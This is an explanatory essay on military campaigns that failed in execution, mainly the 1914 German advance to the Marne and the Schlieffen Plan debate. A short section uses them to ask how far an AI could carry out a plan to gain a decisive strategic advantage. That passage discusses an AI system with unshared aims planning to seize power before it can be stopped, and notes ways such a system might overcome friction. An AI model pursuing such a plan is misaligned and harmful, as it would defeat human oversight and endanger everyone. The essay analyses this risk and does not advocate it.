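# Military campaigns that failed in execution, and what they suggest about AI plans for gaining power

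## What does it mean for a sound plan to fail in execution?

The U.S. Marine Corps defines a military campaign as a set of connected operations that serve one objective in one period and one area. Staffs plan campaigns in advance, sometimes by years, and events seldom follow the plan for long. When a campaign fails, soldiers and historians argue over whether the plan was wrong or the army carried it out badly. That argument matters to writers on artificial intelligence (AI), some of whom fear an AI system that plans better than any human and uses its plans to gain power. How much such a system could achieve depends partly on how much a good plan improves the outcome once somebody has to carry it out.

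Three campaigns of the two world wars are often cited as good plans that somebody spoiled. In August 1914 Germany sent most of its army through Belgium and Luxembourg into northern France, aiming to defeat France within weeks and then turn on Russia. French and British forces counterattacked near the river Marne in early September, and the Germans fell back to the river Aisne and dug in.

Operation Barbarossa, the German invasion of the Soviet Union, began on 22 June 1941. Its planners meant to destroy the Red Army in the western Soviet Union and win the war by the end of autumn. The Germans took hundreds of thousands of prisoners, but in December Soviet forces stopped them outside Moscow and drove them back.

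In Operation Market Garden, from 17 to 25 September 1944, the Allies landed three airborne divisions in the German-occupied Netherlands to seize a chain of bridges, while a British armoured force drove north along one main road to join them. They aimed to cross the Lower Rhine at Arnhem and advance from there into Germany. The armoured force did not reach the Arnhem bridge in time to relieve the British troops holding it, and the survivors of their division withdrew across the river.

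### Strategy, operations and tactics

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz distinguished tactics, the use of troops in a fight, from strategy, the use of fights to achieve the object of the war. He illustrated the difference with a marching column. A general makes a strategic choice when he sends the column along one side of a river because he would rather fight there than on the other. An officer makes a tactical choice when he takes it along the ridge instead of the valley road so that it will be better placed if an enemy appears.

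Modern armies put a third level, the operational level, between strategy and tactics. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Warfighting* (1997), a short statement of the Corps' doctrine, describes strategy as the art of winning wars, tactics as the art of winning battles, and the operational level as the art of winning campaigns. A commander at the operational level decides when, where and on what terms to fight, and when to refuse a battle that would gain him nothing. The level needs its own name because winning battles is not enough to win a war, a point with which the U.S. Marine Corps' *MCDP 1-2* (1997), a companion manual on campaigning, begins. In 1914, 1941 and 1944 the attackers won most of their early fights, but they had trouble winning in the right places, soon enough, and with troops still able to go on.

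### A plan and its execution

A plan is a set of decisions people make beforehand about who goes where, when, with what, and what should follow. Execution is everything they do afterwards to carry out the plan, including changing it. Clausewitz thought that planners could not finish their work at a desk, because they have to guess at much of what they need to know, some of the guesses turn out wrong, and they cannot settle many details ahead of time. He concluded that the strategist has to go into the field with the army and keep altering the plan.

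Clausewitz had little patience with critics who saw genius in the mere idea of marching round an enemy's flank, which generals had done many times. His example was the campaign of 1760, in which Frederick the Great of Prussia tried to get round one flank of a larger Austrian army, then the other, then the first again. Anyone could have thought of that plan, but Clausewitz admired how Frederick carried it out. The army had to stay ready for battle while it marched over terrible roads with thousands of wagons, short of food and often within range of Austrian cannon.

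Frederick's success also depended on correctly judging that the Austrian commander, Daun, was too cautious and too burdened by responsibility to attack camps that looked reckless to everyone else. If he had misread Daun, the same marches carried out with the same skill could have ended in disaster. A historian who knew only the result could not have told how much insight and execution each contributed.

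### Friction

Clausewitz used the word "friction" for the accumulated small difficulties that make a simple plan hard to carry out and separate real war from war on paper. He gave the example of a traveller who expects, towards evening, to cover the last two stages of his route on a good road with hired horses. At the second-to-last station he finds no horses, or bad ones. The country turns hilly, the road gets worse, night falls, and he is glad just to reach the next station and find a miserable bed. None of these setbacks is a disaster, but one delay can make the next one worse. With fresh horses, he might have crossed the hills in daylight.

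An army has many thousands of travellers who have to arrive together. Friction in a machine acts at a few points, and an engineer can allow for it, but in an army it can arise anywhere, because even the least important man in a battalion can hold up the rest. Danger, exhaustion and chance make this worse. Fog can hide the enemy or keep a report from reaching the general, and rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one, so that the battalion misses the battle.

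Small difficulties at each step can make a plan likely to fail. Suppose a plan needs all ten of its steps to succeed, and each has a 90% chance of success, independent of the others. The whole plan then has about a 35% chance of working. With twenty such steps, the chance falls to about 12%.

Planners have two main remedies. One is slack, the spare time, troops or supplies that let a plan absorb a setback. The other is recovery, which means noticing that a step has failed and repairing or replacing it in time. The traveller could have set out at noon, or borrowed a farmer's horse. Both remedies have drawbacks, and an attacker who relies on surprise or speed often feels unable to build in slack.

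Some friction comes from the enemy, the terrain, the weather or luck, and some is created by the army itself. The U.S. Marine Corps lists an unclear goal, a complicated plan, a tangled chain of command and poor coordination among the self-inflicted causes. This distinction matters when judging planners, because they can't control the weather but do choose how many things must go right at the same time.

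In an interview with the business magazine Acumen, Stephen Bungay, a management consultant and military historian, said that friction arises because people have limited knowledge and wills of their own. Information degrades as it passes from one person to the next. The receiver may mistake the words, get the words right but misunderstand them, or understand them but act differently because his position gives him other interests. All this happens before an opponent does anything. Bungay concluded that friction is normal and that an organisation should expect it from the start, instead of making a plan first and then adjusting it slightly for risk.

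His model was Helmuth von Moltke the Elder, the Prussian chief of staff who beat France in 1870–71. Moltke told his commanders what he wanted to achieve and why, and left the means to them, so that they could change course without waiting for new orders. (His nephew of the same name commanded the German armies in 1914.)

Clausewitz was less hopeful about remedies. He wrote that a commander with an iron will can overcome friction, but wears out his army in doing so. The only thing he could name that reduces friction was experience of war. He recommended peacetime exercises that included confusion and fatigue, since a soldier who has met these even once is half prepared for them, but he considered such exercises a weak substitute for experience of war.

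### The culminating point

Friction hinders any military movement, and an attack also usually grows weaker as it succeeds. Clausewitz listed the reasons. The attacker has to occupy the land he takes and guard the roads behind him. He loses men to battle and sickness, his supply depots fall further behind, enemy fortresses tie down his troops, his own side eases its efforts, and his allies may desert him.

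Suppose an army of 100,000 attacks one of 60,000. The attacker loses 10,000 men for every 100 kilometres it advances, while the defender gains 5,000 by falling back on its reserves. After 200 kilometres the attacker still leads by 80,000 to 70,000. After 300 kilometres it is outnumbered 75,000 to 70,000, even though it holds more ground than at any earlier point.

An attack reaches its culminating point when the attacker has become too weak to continue safely. Clausewitz thought that few attacks lead straight to peace, and that most leave the attacker with just enough strength to defend what he holds and wait for a settlement. If he goes further, the counterattack is usually much stronger than his own attack. The culminating point is hard to find because a general has to estimate the strength and morale of both sides from poor information, and the wish for more territory draws him past it.

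The exception, which matters for all three campaigns, is that an attacker can keep or even increase its lead if the defender loses strength faster. Clausewitz considered this rare, but a plan for a quick knockout depends on it.

### Five kinds of failure

A failure of insight occurs when a plan rests on a false belief about the enemy, the ground or one's own resources. A failure of execution occurs when timing, supply, communication or coordination breaks down while people carry out the plan. In the invented examples below, a division has orders to cross a river at dawn and take the town on the far bank.

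| Kind of failure | What goes wrong | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | The plan rests on a false belief | The staff thinks that a few tired companies hold the town, and a fresh division is waiting there. |
| Timing | A step comes too late or too early for the steps that depend on it | The boats arrive at noon, after the defenders have had six hours of daylight to bring up guns. |
| Supply | Troops lack the food, fuel, ammunition or transport to go on | The division takes the town and fires its last shells an hour before the counterattack. |
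| Communication | Orders or reports do not arrive, or arrive garbled | A messenger loses his way, and a regiment marches to a bridge that no longer stands. |
| Coordination | Units have the information they need, but their actions do not fit together | The artillery stops firing twenty minutes before the infantry reaches the bank. |

Real setbacks often fall into more than one of these categories. A lost message can delay one regiment and leave another to fight alone. Supply failures are the hardest to classify, because the same shortage can have different causes. If the shells ran out because trucks broke down on the road, supply failed. If they ran out because the staff had counted on trucks that the army never owned, the plan rested on a false belief about the army's means, and the failure was one of insight.

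Clausewitz separated supply from the conduct of war in the strict sense, treating it as an activity that influences the fighting only through its results. But he granted that the need to feed the troops commonly shapes a general's strategy. The separation is even harder to maintain for an army that burns fuel with every kilometre.

Plans without slack are harder to classify. If Bungay is right that friction is normal, then a staff that allows for none has a false belief about war, and its failure is one of insight even if each mishap was bad luck. But taken to its limit, this reasoning would count almost every failed plan as misconceived, and would excuse every commander who bungled a job that a competent one could have done.

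### Why the question arises for AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. A related worry about AI is that systems will become better than people at planning, and that one whose aims people do not share will work out a plan to gain such a lead and carry it out before anyone can stop it. The last step rests on the assumption that an actor with a good enough plan can also execute it.

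Clausewitz gives a reason for doubt, since he held that nobody can learn to handle friction from theory alone. But a better planner might foresee friction, leave more slack and recover faster, and copies of one program might misunderstand each other less often than officers do. Writers on AI disagree about how far military history applies to AI, if it does at all. Three campaigns famous for failing are also a poor guide to how often good plans succeed.

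### The disputed word "sound"

Calling a plan sound can mean that it was reasonable given what its makers knew, that it would have worked if everything had gone as planned, or, more strictly, that it would have worked despite an ordinary amount of trouble. People who agree on every fact of a campaign can still disagree about whether its plan was sound because they mean different things by the word.

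Hindsight also distorts judgments about plans. A military historian writing for HistoryNet admits that his profession loves the "perfect plan" and likes to show a commander's genius before the shooting starts. His example is the German defeat of France in 1940, the textbook case of such a plan, in which much also went wrong for the Germans. He also warns against the opposite habit of finding a general's errors from a desk decades later.

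It is disputed whether any of the three campaigns had a sound plan. Defenders of the Market Garden plan blame late landings and bad weather, while critics point to its reliance on a single road and to warnings about German tanks near Arnhem. German generals who had fought in Barbarossa later blamed Hitler's interference and the Russian winter, but some historians hold that the German army could never have been supplied well enough to win. The dispute over the 1914 campaign began after the war, when officers who had admired Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the German general staff until the start of 1906, claimed that he had left a winning plan and that the younger Moltke had ruined it. Their critics answer that no army of the time could have marched so far and kept itself supplied, and at least one historian doubts that Schlieffen left such a war plan.

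## Why did the German advance of 1914 stop at the Marne?

In August 1914 Germany deployed seven armies in the west. The three on the right, or northern, wing had about 760,000 men and had to march through Belgium and swing down into France like a door hinged near the fortress of Metz. Alexander von Kluck's First Army was on the outside and had the longest march. Karl von Bülow's Second Army marched beside it, and Max von Hausen's Third Army came next. The three had to stay roughly level, because an army that ran ahead exposed its flank and one that fell behind left a gap. Historians still argue about whether anyone could have completed the movement, but they know a good deal about how it failed.

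Helmuth von Moltke the Younger directed the campaign from the Oberste Heeresleitung (OHL), the German supreme army command. Before the war he had written that his hardest task would be to form a picture of the situation from scanty and inaccurate reports. He warned that if each army then followed its own aims, the supreme commander would have given up control.

In *Mission Command During the War of Movement in World War I*, Sonnenberger (2014), a lieutenant colonel in today's German army, examined what commanders knew when they made seven decisions on the German right wing between 8 August and 9 September. He judged that they acted professionally, without erratic behaviour or pursuit of personal gain, but lacked a common picture of the battle, a clear chain of command and an agreed purpose for the right wing.

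### Liège

The first phase went as planned. In 312 hours about 11,000 trains carried the German armies to their assembly areas. The right wing then had to pass through a gap 16 kilometres wide between the Ardennes forest and the Dutch border, and the Belgian forts at Liège covered the gap.

The German general staff expected a garrison of up to 9,000 men at Liège and planned to rush the city. The first troops arrived on 4 August and met 30,000 defenders, who threw them back with heavy losses. Four days later the Germans held the citadel but only one of the forts. The corps doing the fighting had no communications detachment, so neither Bülow nor the supreme command (OHL) had a clear idea of what was happening. Moltke could go round Liège through the neutral Netherlands or wait four more days for heavy siege guns. With his consent, Bülow took over the fight, doubled the number of troops and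 stopped the assaults until the guns came. The guns knocked out the forts one by one between 12 and 16 August.

The staff's mistake about the garrison was a failure of insight, and many men died because of it, but it probably did little to stop the campaign. Fire Direction Center's *Decisive Battles* (2026), a blog series on the frontier battles, reports estimates of the delay ranging from none to four or five days. According to the German official history, First Army reached Mons, in southern Belgium, on schedule on 23 August.

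### One army under another

On 17 August Moltke moved his headquarters, the OHL, forward to Koblenz on the Rhine. According to Sonnenberger, he also put Kluck's army under Bülow's orders, because the right wing needed somebody on the spot to coordinate it. Moltke would have put Third Army under Bülow as well, but its commander, Hausen, was senior to Bülow and led the troops of Saxony, a kingdom within the German Empire, so Bülow had to secure his cooperation by agreement.

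Kluck resented the order. He thought First Army was there to outflank the enemy, and that Bülow would hold it back. Bülow wanted the armies close enough to help each other and hoped to surround the French Fifth Army in front of him. The leaders of the two armies met on the day of the order, but Sonnenberger found no sign that they discussed this difference.

Within a week, Bülow had drawn Kluck in for a joint attack, though Kluck wanted to press on to the south-west. Neither Kluck nor the German high command (OHL) knew where the British Expeditionary Force was. They guessed it was at Lille, about 50 kilometres away, but it was directly in front of Kluck's First Army. A wider swing might have taken Kluck round the British flank, but he met them head-on at Mons.

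On the other side of Bülow, Hausen's Third Army had a chance to cut off the French Fifth Army by crossing the river Meuse and attacking behind it. Bülow asked Hausen to strike towards Second Army instead, while the commander of Fourth Army, his other neighbour, proposed a thrust further south. Hausen spent the night of 22 August weighing the two requests. Moltke's order to go south arrived at dawn, when the attack was already under way, and Third Army split into three groups, none of them strong enough to cut off the French. It took ten and a half hours for Third Army to send a message to the OHL and get a reply.

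### How messages travelled

The OHL at Koblenz was 250 kilometres from the right wing, and it moved to Luxembourg at the end of August. Moltke had several reasons to stay well back. One was that he wanted to keep Kaiser Wilhelm II, the nominal supreme commander, away from the conduct of operations because the Kaiser's amateurism alarmed him.

Radio was the main link between Moltke and the right wing. According to *Communications Telephone*, each army headquarters there had two sets of different makes, which could not exchange messages with each other. The newer had a range of 250 to 300 kilometres and the older about 100. The supreme command (OHL) had one set for all its armies, and the corps had none. *The Auftragstaktik Problem* adds that the French transmitter on the Eiffel Tower usually drowned out German signals, so operators had to send them again. *Fire Direction Center* explains that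 a single station's signal could cover a huge part of the radio band, and operators could not tune it out with the receivers of the day.

The German armies carried too little telephone wire for the distance they marched. A regular corps had 128 to 160 kilometres of it and a reserve corps as little as 72, while First Army marched about 500 kilometres in a month. By 3 September the lines from the rear had reached only the Luxembourg border. In peacetime manoeuvres the army had used the civilian telephone network, so its generals had rarely practised commanding without one.

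Clerks also had to encipher each message, pass it through relay stations and decipher it at the other end, so army commanders kept their reports short. They tended to announce victories without giving the numbers of prisoners and captured guns, which might have shown Moltke that the French were retreating in good order.

Messages took longer to arrive as the armies advanced. Roads to the Great War (2024) gives eight to twelve hours for a radio message during the battle of the Marne, and Sonnenberger gives up to 24 hours one way by the end. At that rate, an army received Moltke's answer two days after sending its report. An army in pursuit could march 40 kilometres or more in that time.

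Equipment caused only part of the communication problems. The German manual of 1910 excused units in battle from keeping information flowing and told higher headquarters to send officers forward to collect it. Sonnenberger found little evidence that army commanders worried about keeping Moltke or one another informed, except when they wanted help. He also found no mention of anyone using aircraft to carry messages between them.

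### Fewer troops and a new direction

By 27 August Moltke had received many reports of victory. He doubted that his armies had won the decisive battle he needed, but he still took two corps from the right wing and sent them to East Prussia, which the Russians had invaded. They were still on their way when the Germans there won the battle of Tannenberg. Two more corps stayed behind to deal with Antwerp, where the Belgian army had taken refuge, and the French fortress of Maubeuge. These detachments, casualties and sickness cut First and Second Armies from 580,000 men at the start of August to 372,000 at the Marne. HistoryNet asks whether one of the corps sent east could have filled the gap that later opened between the two armies. Nobody can know, but Moltke had given up troops that the right wing could have used as a reserve.

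He also made Kluck independent again on 27 August and told him to advance west of the river Oise, which would have led First Army towards the west side of Paris. Two days later the French turned and attacked Bülow near St Quentin and Guise, and Bülow asked for help. Kluck sent a single division and continued on his course. By 30 August the enemy in front of him had fled to the west and south-west. He then turned south to help Bülow and strike the French Fifth Army from the side. This took First Army east of Paris, and its leading troops crossed the Marne on 3 September.

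Later critics charged that Kluck had wrecked the plan by this turn. Sonnenberger defends him, noting that Schlieffen's last war game, in 1905, covered routes on both sides of Paris. Kluck said he told the OHL of the turn the same evening and won its approval. Sonnenberger believes him, because the OHL soon approved a similar turn by Hausen on the understanding that Bülow would join it. In the German official history, however, Hausen turned first and the others had to follow. In both accounts, Moltke accepted the change. The turn shortened the march of a tired army, but it left First Army's right flank open to any troops the French could collect in Paris.

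Moltke saw the danger, and on the evening of 2 September he ordered the right wing to drive the French south-east, away from Paris. First Army was to follow behind and to one side of Second Army, guarding the flank. The order would have made sense if the two armies had been level, but Kluck's First Army was a day's march ahead of Bülow's Second, and two of its corps were already at the Marne. To obey, Kluck would have had to stop in the middle of a pursuit. He decided that pushing the French away from Paris was the main point of the order, so he went on with three corps and left the rest to cover his flank. He did inform the OHL and his neighbours.

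Sonnenberger calls Kluck's decision proper initiative and the risk manageable, whereas HistoryNet says that he disobeyed. Moltke had told him both to push and to guard, and Kluck pushed at the expense of guarding. He did not know that a new French army, the Sixth, was gathering near Paris.

On 4 September Moltke changed the plan again. The First and Second Armies were to halt and face Paris, while the German centre and left sought a decisive victory further east. The order reached Kluck on the morning of 5 September, after his corps had resumed their march. It took him completely by surprise, and obeying it meant a withdrawal of two to three days. He learned the reasons only that evening, when a staff officer from the OHL, Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch, arrived by car.

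### Delegation in 1870 and in 1914

Kluck's conduct fitted a habit German officers learned throughout their careers. Under Auftragstaktik, roughly "mission tactics", the elder Moltke set an aim and left the means to his subordinates. The infantry regulations of 1906 made it an officer's duty to change an order that no longer suited the situation, provided he reported the change and took responsibility for it.

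The habit of generals acting on their own suited the war of 1870 against France. The Prussian armies marched towards the enemy, and whichever unit met the French first held them in front while neighbouring units marched towards the sound of the guns and attacked the French flank. Such a general was rarely far wrong, because he was aiming at the enemy army and could hear where it was. The royal headquarters also travelled close behind. On 17 August 1870 the king rode to the battlefield with his whole staff, and the elder Moltke gave orders directly to the corps.

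Command by general directives had already gone wrong in 1870. General Steinmetz was supposed to go round the French flank, but he attacked straight ahead at Spicheren, blocked roads set aside for a neighbouring army and spoiled a planned encirclement. The elder Moltke responded by taking control of the roads himself and sending direct orders. Once the campaign became a pursuit, he gave his commanders back their freedom. He could change how closely he controlled them because he was near enough to see what they were doing.

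The German armies were wheeling together on a timetable, so their commanders could not decide what to do from the fighting nearby. The right move for Kluck on any given day depended on where Bülow was, and he often did not know. The commanders also disagreed about the aim. Kluck was trying to outflank the whole Allied line, while Bülow and Hausen wanted to encircle the French army in front of them. Moltke's directives moved between the two ideas, from a broad pursuit on 27 August to an envelopment on 2 September. Auftragstaktik, the practice of letting subordinates decide how to achieve a given aim, works when subordinates who cannot ask for orders would all make the same choice, and these commanders would not have.

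*The Auftragstaktik Problem* argues that Moltke needed a permanent line to his army commanders, so that he could talk through each change with them, or, failing that, an army group headquarters halfway to the front, under a general strong enough to control both Kluck and Bülow. Germany had neither in 1914, and Sonnenberger found no pre-war discussion of whether a wheeling advance needed a different kind of command from the campaigns of 1870. The messages failed in September because of poor communications, but the staff could have found out in peacetime how far its radios and wire would reach. To that extent, the plan rested on a false belief about the army's own means.

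### Joffre's trains and visits

The French commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, had made a worse start than Moltke. He expected the main German attack further east and sent his armies forward into Lorraine and the Ardennes, where they were badly defeated. By 24 August he had accepted that his plan had collapsed and that the Germans were coming through Belgium in great strength.

He then used the railways to build a new left wing. On 26 August he broke up the Army of Alsace, at the other end of the front, and sent much of it to Paris. Between 31 August and 2 September he moved about four corps, plus other infantry and cavalry, from Lorraine and the east. Some of these troops joined General Maunoury's new Sixth Army near Paris, and others helped to form a new Ninth Army further east. The French had 17.5 divisions facing the German right wing on 23 August and 41 on 6 September.

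The retreat made this easier, because each day's march brought the French closer to undamaged railways and depots and took the Germans further from theirs. Moltke left 331,000 men on his left wing. HistoryNet attributes his failure to shift more of them to technical difficulties and "downright stodginess". Trains would have had to take them the long way round, over lines the Belgians had damaged, and the troops would then have had to march from the railhead.

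Joffre also spent much of his time on the road. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* compares how he and Moltke dealt with generals who resisted orders. On 28 August Joffre told Charles Lanrezac, who commanded the French Fifth Army, to attack Bülow. Lanrezac refused because he thought he faced three German armies and could not count on the British. Joffre sent a staff officer to explain, as Moltke would have done, and Lanrezac refused again. The next day Joffre drove 189 kilometres to Lanrezac's headquarters, ready to dismiss him on the spot, and Lanrezac attacked. The resulting battle drew Kluck to the east of Paris. Joffre dismissed Lanrezac a few days later anyway, and by his own count he removed the commanders of two armies, ten corps and 38 divisions. On 5 September he went to British headquarters and persuaded Field Marshal French to join the counterattack.

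Moltke had to manage the emperor, and he had no deputy like the one who ran Joffre's headquarters while Joffre travelled. He did not meet any of his army commanders between 2 August and 11 September.

### The gap

Maunoury's Sixth Army ran into Kluck's flank guard near the river Ourcq on 5 September, a day before Joffre's general attack. Kluck wanted to destroy Maunoury's army, not just hold it off, and he quickly pulled his corps back across the Marne and turned his own army to face west. Some of his men marched about 130 kilometres in two days.

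Each corps that Kluck moved towards the Ourcq left more empty ground between him and Bülow, who was fighting the French Fifth and Ninth Armies to the south. The gap grew to about 50 kilometres, covered only by cavalry and a few other troops. On 7 September Bülow drew back his right wing under French pressure, which widened the gap without Kluck's knowledge. The British Expeditionary Force advanced into it, outnumbering the Germans there perhaps ten to one, but moved only 40 kilometres in three days.

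By the evening of 8 September Moltke had heard nothing from First or Second Army for two days.

| Commander | What he believed on 8 September | What he did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Moltke, in Luxembourg | The enemy might already have cut off First Army | Kluck expected to win the next day |
| Kluck, near the Ourcq | He could beat Maunoury before the slow British mattered | Bülow had withdrawn his right wing the day before |
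| Bülow, south of the Marne | Kluck should break off his battle and close the gap | Kluck was close to turning Maunoury's flank |

### Hentsch's journey

Moltke stayed in Luxembourg and sent Hentsch again, this time to all five armies between Verdun and Paris. He gave his instructions orally, and nobody wrote them down at the time. The only document from those weeks that describes them is Hentsch's report of 15 September, written after the retreat. *The Reverse Side of Auftragstaktik part 4* says it is still unclear whether Hentsch had the power to order a retreat.

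In the afternoon Hentsch found the commanders of Fifth, Fourth and Third Armies confident. He reached Second Army that evening and saw its headquarters vehicles parked facing the rear. Bülow told him his troops were burnt to cinders, and during the meeting news arrived that the French had broken into the army's right wing. Hentsch thought First and Second Armies would both have to withdraw. Bülow suggested instead that Kluck alone pull First Army back to close the gap between them, and they agreed that Second Army could hold if he did.

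Early on 9 September Bülow's scouts reported more enemy columns moving into the gap between his army and Kluck's. He ordered his army to retreat without consulting Kluck, while Hentsch was still on the road. Late that morning Hentsch reached First Army and told its chief of staff, Hermann von Kuhl, that Bülow's army had been reduced to cinders. He did not pass on the previous evening's conclusion that Bülow could hold if First Army came to him. Kuhl was astonished, because he thought the British had been too slow to make the gap dangerous and that his own right wing was about to outflank Maunoury. Hentsch then invoked Moltke's authority, drew a line of retreat on Kuhl's map and ordered First Army back. Neither man sent for Kluck, who was a few metres away.

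Peyton March, chief of staff of the U.S. Army after the war, marvelled that the German generals had listened to Hentsch, an unknown lieutenant colonel, and proposed that the Allies honour him in their hall of fame. Magistoria's *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020) reproduces the story from a book by the historian Holger Herwig. German officers found the generals' obedience less strange. Roads to the Great War explains that a general staff officer could give orders in his chief's name, since the chief expected the officer to know his wishes. Kuhl had served 22 years on that staff and knew Hentsch well. The custom gave Moltke a way to reach his armies when the radio failed, but the officer he sent could know little more than he did.

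### Supply and exhaustion

The armies that met at the Marne had been marching for a month. A German corps ate about 130 tons of food and fodder a day and filled 50 kilometres of road. By early September First Army was some 140 kilometres beyond its railhead, and 60 per cent of its trucks had broken down. Horses had to do most of the hauling, and according to *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses* the planners had made no special arrangements for fodder, although the army had one horse for every three men, up from one for every four in 1870.

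The military historian Martin van Creveld examined the campaign in *Supplying War* (1977), and Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"* summarizes his general argument. In 1870–71 the Prussians fired fewer rounds than they had carried at the start, and they could live off the country while they kept moving. By 1914 an army could still find much of its food on the way, but it needed a constant flow of shells and spare parts, which tied it to the railway. At the Marne, van Creveld found no unit that had lost a fight because it lacked supplies, but he concluded that the railheads were too far behind to support an effective pursuit if the Germans had won.

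David Stahel, a historian of the German army, disagreed in 2009, placing the culminating point of the offensive before the battle began. The right wing was then about 100 kilometres from its nearest railhead, and underfed horses needed a week for the round trip, which left the armies disastrously short of ammunition. Petersen (2008), a U.S. Marine Corps logistics officer, goes further in *The Schlieffen War Plan* and blames the failure of the whole plan on supply problems that Schlieffen and Moltke knew about and chose to ignore.

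Part of the disagreement comes from the two men asking different questions. Van Creveld looks for battles lost because units ran out of supplies, but an army can avoid that and still arrive too weak to win. Bülow's army had 260,000 men at the start of the war and 154,000 in September, and it suffered more than 26,000 casualties before the battle. On 8 September Hausen surprised the French with a night attack and drove them back 13 kilometres, but his men were too tired to go on. Kluck's men were also exhausted but were still gaining ground on the morning of 9 September. Exhaustion helps to explain why the Germans had no reserve to put into the gap. Supply matters more for what they could have done after a victory.

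### Did Hentsch throw away a victory?

After the war, many German officers blamed the retreat on a pessimistic staff officer who had talked two armies into it. They said First Army had been hours from routing Maunoury and the British were too timid to matter. The German official history treated victory on the Ourcq as certain.

The officers were right about some of the facts. Kluck's attack was going well. Hentsch had come to First Army with his mind largely made up and had given Kuhl a one-sided report of Bülow's position. If Hentsch had repeated the whole conversation, Kuhl would at least have known that Bülow had been willing to hold his ground the night before.

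By then, however, Bülow was already retreating on his own order. If Hentsch had stayed in Luxembourg, Kluck would still have heard from Bülow on 9 September that Second Army was retreating, and the British and the French Fifth Army would still have been coming in behind Kluck. He could have gone on for perhaps a day. Hentsch did encourage Bülow's pessimism on the evening of 8 September, so he was partly responsible for that order, but the enemy columns that convinced Bülow to retreat were real.

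The Germans were also outnumbered, which made a larger victory unlikely. Kluck had 128 battalions against 191, and Bülow and Hausen had 134 between them against 268. Moltke's chief of operations, Gerhard Tappen, had claimed success throughout August, but he admitted after the war that a victory on the Ourcq would not have decided anything. He thought that the British would have fought on even if Paris had fallen, and that both sides would have ended up exhausted and in stalemate. Given where the railheads were, that seems the likelier outcome. According to the German edition of his book, Herwig rejects the habit of blaming Moltke and Hentsch alone, and attributes the failure to poor communication, supply troubles and skilful French operations as well as the mistakes of individual commanders.

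Because of Hentsch's retreat, Germany never found out whether it could have won the battle. Tappen himself wondered whether Kluck had owed it to his troops to fight to the end.

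## Was the Schlieffen Plan sound?

Many of the officers who blamed Hentsch for the retreat also blamed Moltke. They said that Alfred von Schlieffen had left Moltke, his successor, a plan that could not fail, and that Moltke had spoiled it before the war began. They meant a memorandum titled "War against France". Schlieffen dated it December 1905 but finished it early in 1906, just after he retired, and gave it to Moltke that February. The public could not read the whole text until 1956.

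### What Schlieffen wrote

In *The Schlieffen Plan (1905)*, available in English from German History in Documents and Images, Schlieffen assumed that France would stay on the defensive, because it could not count on effective help from Russia. Russia had just lost a war against Japan and was in the middle of a revolution. He therefore planned to put the whole German field army in the west.

France had a line of fortresses along the German border from Belfort to Verdun. Schlieffen thought a frontal attack on these was unlikely to succeed and a detour through Switzerland would take too long. He proposed going round the northern end, through Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands, which were all neutral. A powerful right wing would then push the French army eastwards against the back of its own fortresses and the Swiss border, and destroy it there.

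Popular accounts usually stop at this point, but Schlieffen went on to ask what would happen if the French fell back. They might hold the rivers Aisne and Oise, or retreat behind the Marne or the Seine. Some German troops would then have to march round the west and south of Paris while others attacked along the whole front. He calculated that this would take 33½ corps, with seven marching round Paris and six more encircling it. However Germany prepared, he wrote, it would be "too weak to continue operations in this direction", because an attacker's strength shrinks while the defender's grows. Schlieffen was applying Clausewitz's argument about the culminating point to his own offensive.

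Schlieffen's answer was to find more troops. He counted 26½ active corps, which formed the standing army, and 14 reserve corps, which had older men and less equipment. He wanted to raise at least eight more corps after mobilisation from replacement battalions and other spare units, for a total of at least 48½. He complained that France had 995 battalions in its field army and 39 million people, while Germany had 971 battalions and 56 million people.

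Moltke went to war in 1914 with a much smaller force than the Schlieffen Plan called for. The historian Terence Holmes compared the two forces.

| | Schlieffen's memorandum | Moltke in 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies | France, perhaps with Britain | France, Britain, Belgium and Russia |
| Corps in the west | 48½ (about 1.36 million front-line troops) | 34 (about 970,000) |
| Corps for the final advance on the Paris–Verdun front | 33½, of which 25 active | 22, of which 15 active |
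| Neutral countries to cross | Luxembourg, Belgium, the Netherlands | Luxembourg, Belgium |

Moltke had to keep an army in East Prussia because Russia had recovered. He left the Netherlands neutral so that Germany could import goods through it and the British would not gain a base there. Germany had not created the extra corps. German History in Documents and Images still introduces the memorandum as Schlieffen's answer to a war on two fronts, with a small force holding off the Russians, although he ruled out effective Russian help in his first sentence.

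### The officers' defence

Hermann von Kuhl, the officer who had accepted Hentsch's order to retreat, claimed in 1920 that Schlieffen's plan "inevitably would have led to victory" if the army had stuck to it (quoted in Ehlert, Epkenhans and Gross, *The Schlieffen Plan*, 2014). Wilhelm Groener, who had run the army's railways in 1914, and Wolfgang Foerster, a retired lieutenant colonel, took the same view. All three became known as members of the Schlieffen School, which mainly blamed Moltke for strengthening his left wing in Lorraine at the expense of the right.

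These men had reputations to defend. If the plan was perfect and Moltke had ruined it, the General Staff that had trained them was not to blame for losing the war. Moltke had died in 1916 and could not respond.

They also had privileged access to the evidence. Moltke had kept the memorandum so secret that several of his department heads, among them Erich Ludendorff and Gerhard Tappen, said after the war that they had never seen it. Foerster and the official historians quoted parts of it from 1925. The Reichsarchiv, the state archive that held the General Staff's papers, let only selected people use them, and its first president was Foerster's father-in-law. In 1934 a retired general asked to publish Schlieffen's later memorandum, from 1912. Foerster refused because Schlieffen had wanted to march through the Netherlands, and publication would hurt Germany's case that it was not guilty of starting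 the war.

However, the link between Schlieffen and the campaign predates the Schlieffen School. On 10 September 1914 the Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, wrote in his diary that Schlieffen's notes had come to an end, and so had Moltke's wits. The Bavarian representative at headquarters wrote that Moltke and his staff could only turn the handle and run Schlieffen's film, and were lost when the roll got stuck. Both men were critics of Moltke, but neither yet had a post-war reputation to protect. Not every staff officer joined the School, either. Georg Wetzell, a former head of operations at the OHL, said openly that Moltke had improved the plan.

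Hans Delbrück, a history professor in Berlin, replied that Germany had used the wrong plan. Before the war he had argued that the rival alliances were too evenly matched for a quick victory. He now said Germany should have defended in the west and attacked in the east, as the elder Moltke had planned in the 1870s and 1880s. Germany could then have left Belgium alone, making Britain less keen to fight, and worked towards a negotiated peace. The officers answered that an offensive into Russia would have ended like Napoleon's in 1812, and that Germany could win only by beating its strongest enemies, France and Britain.

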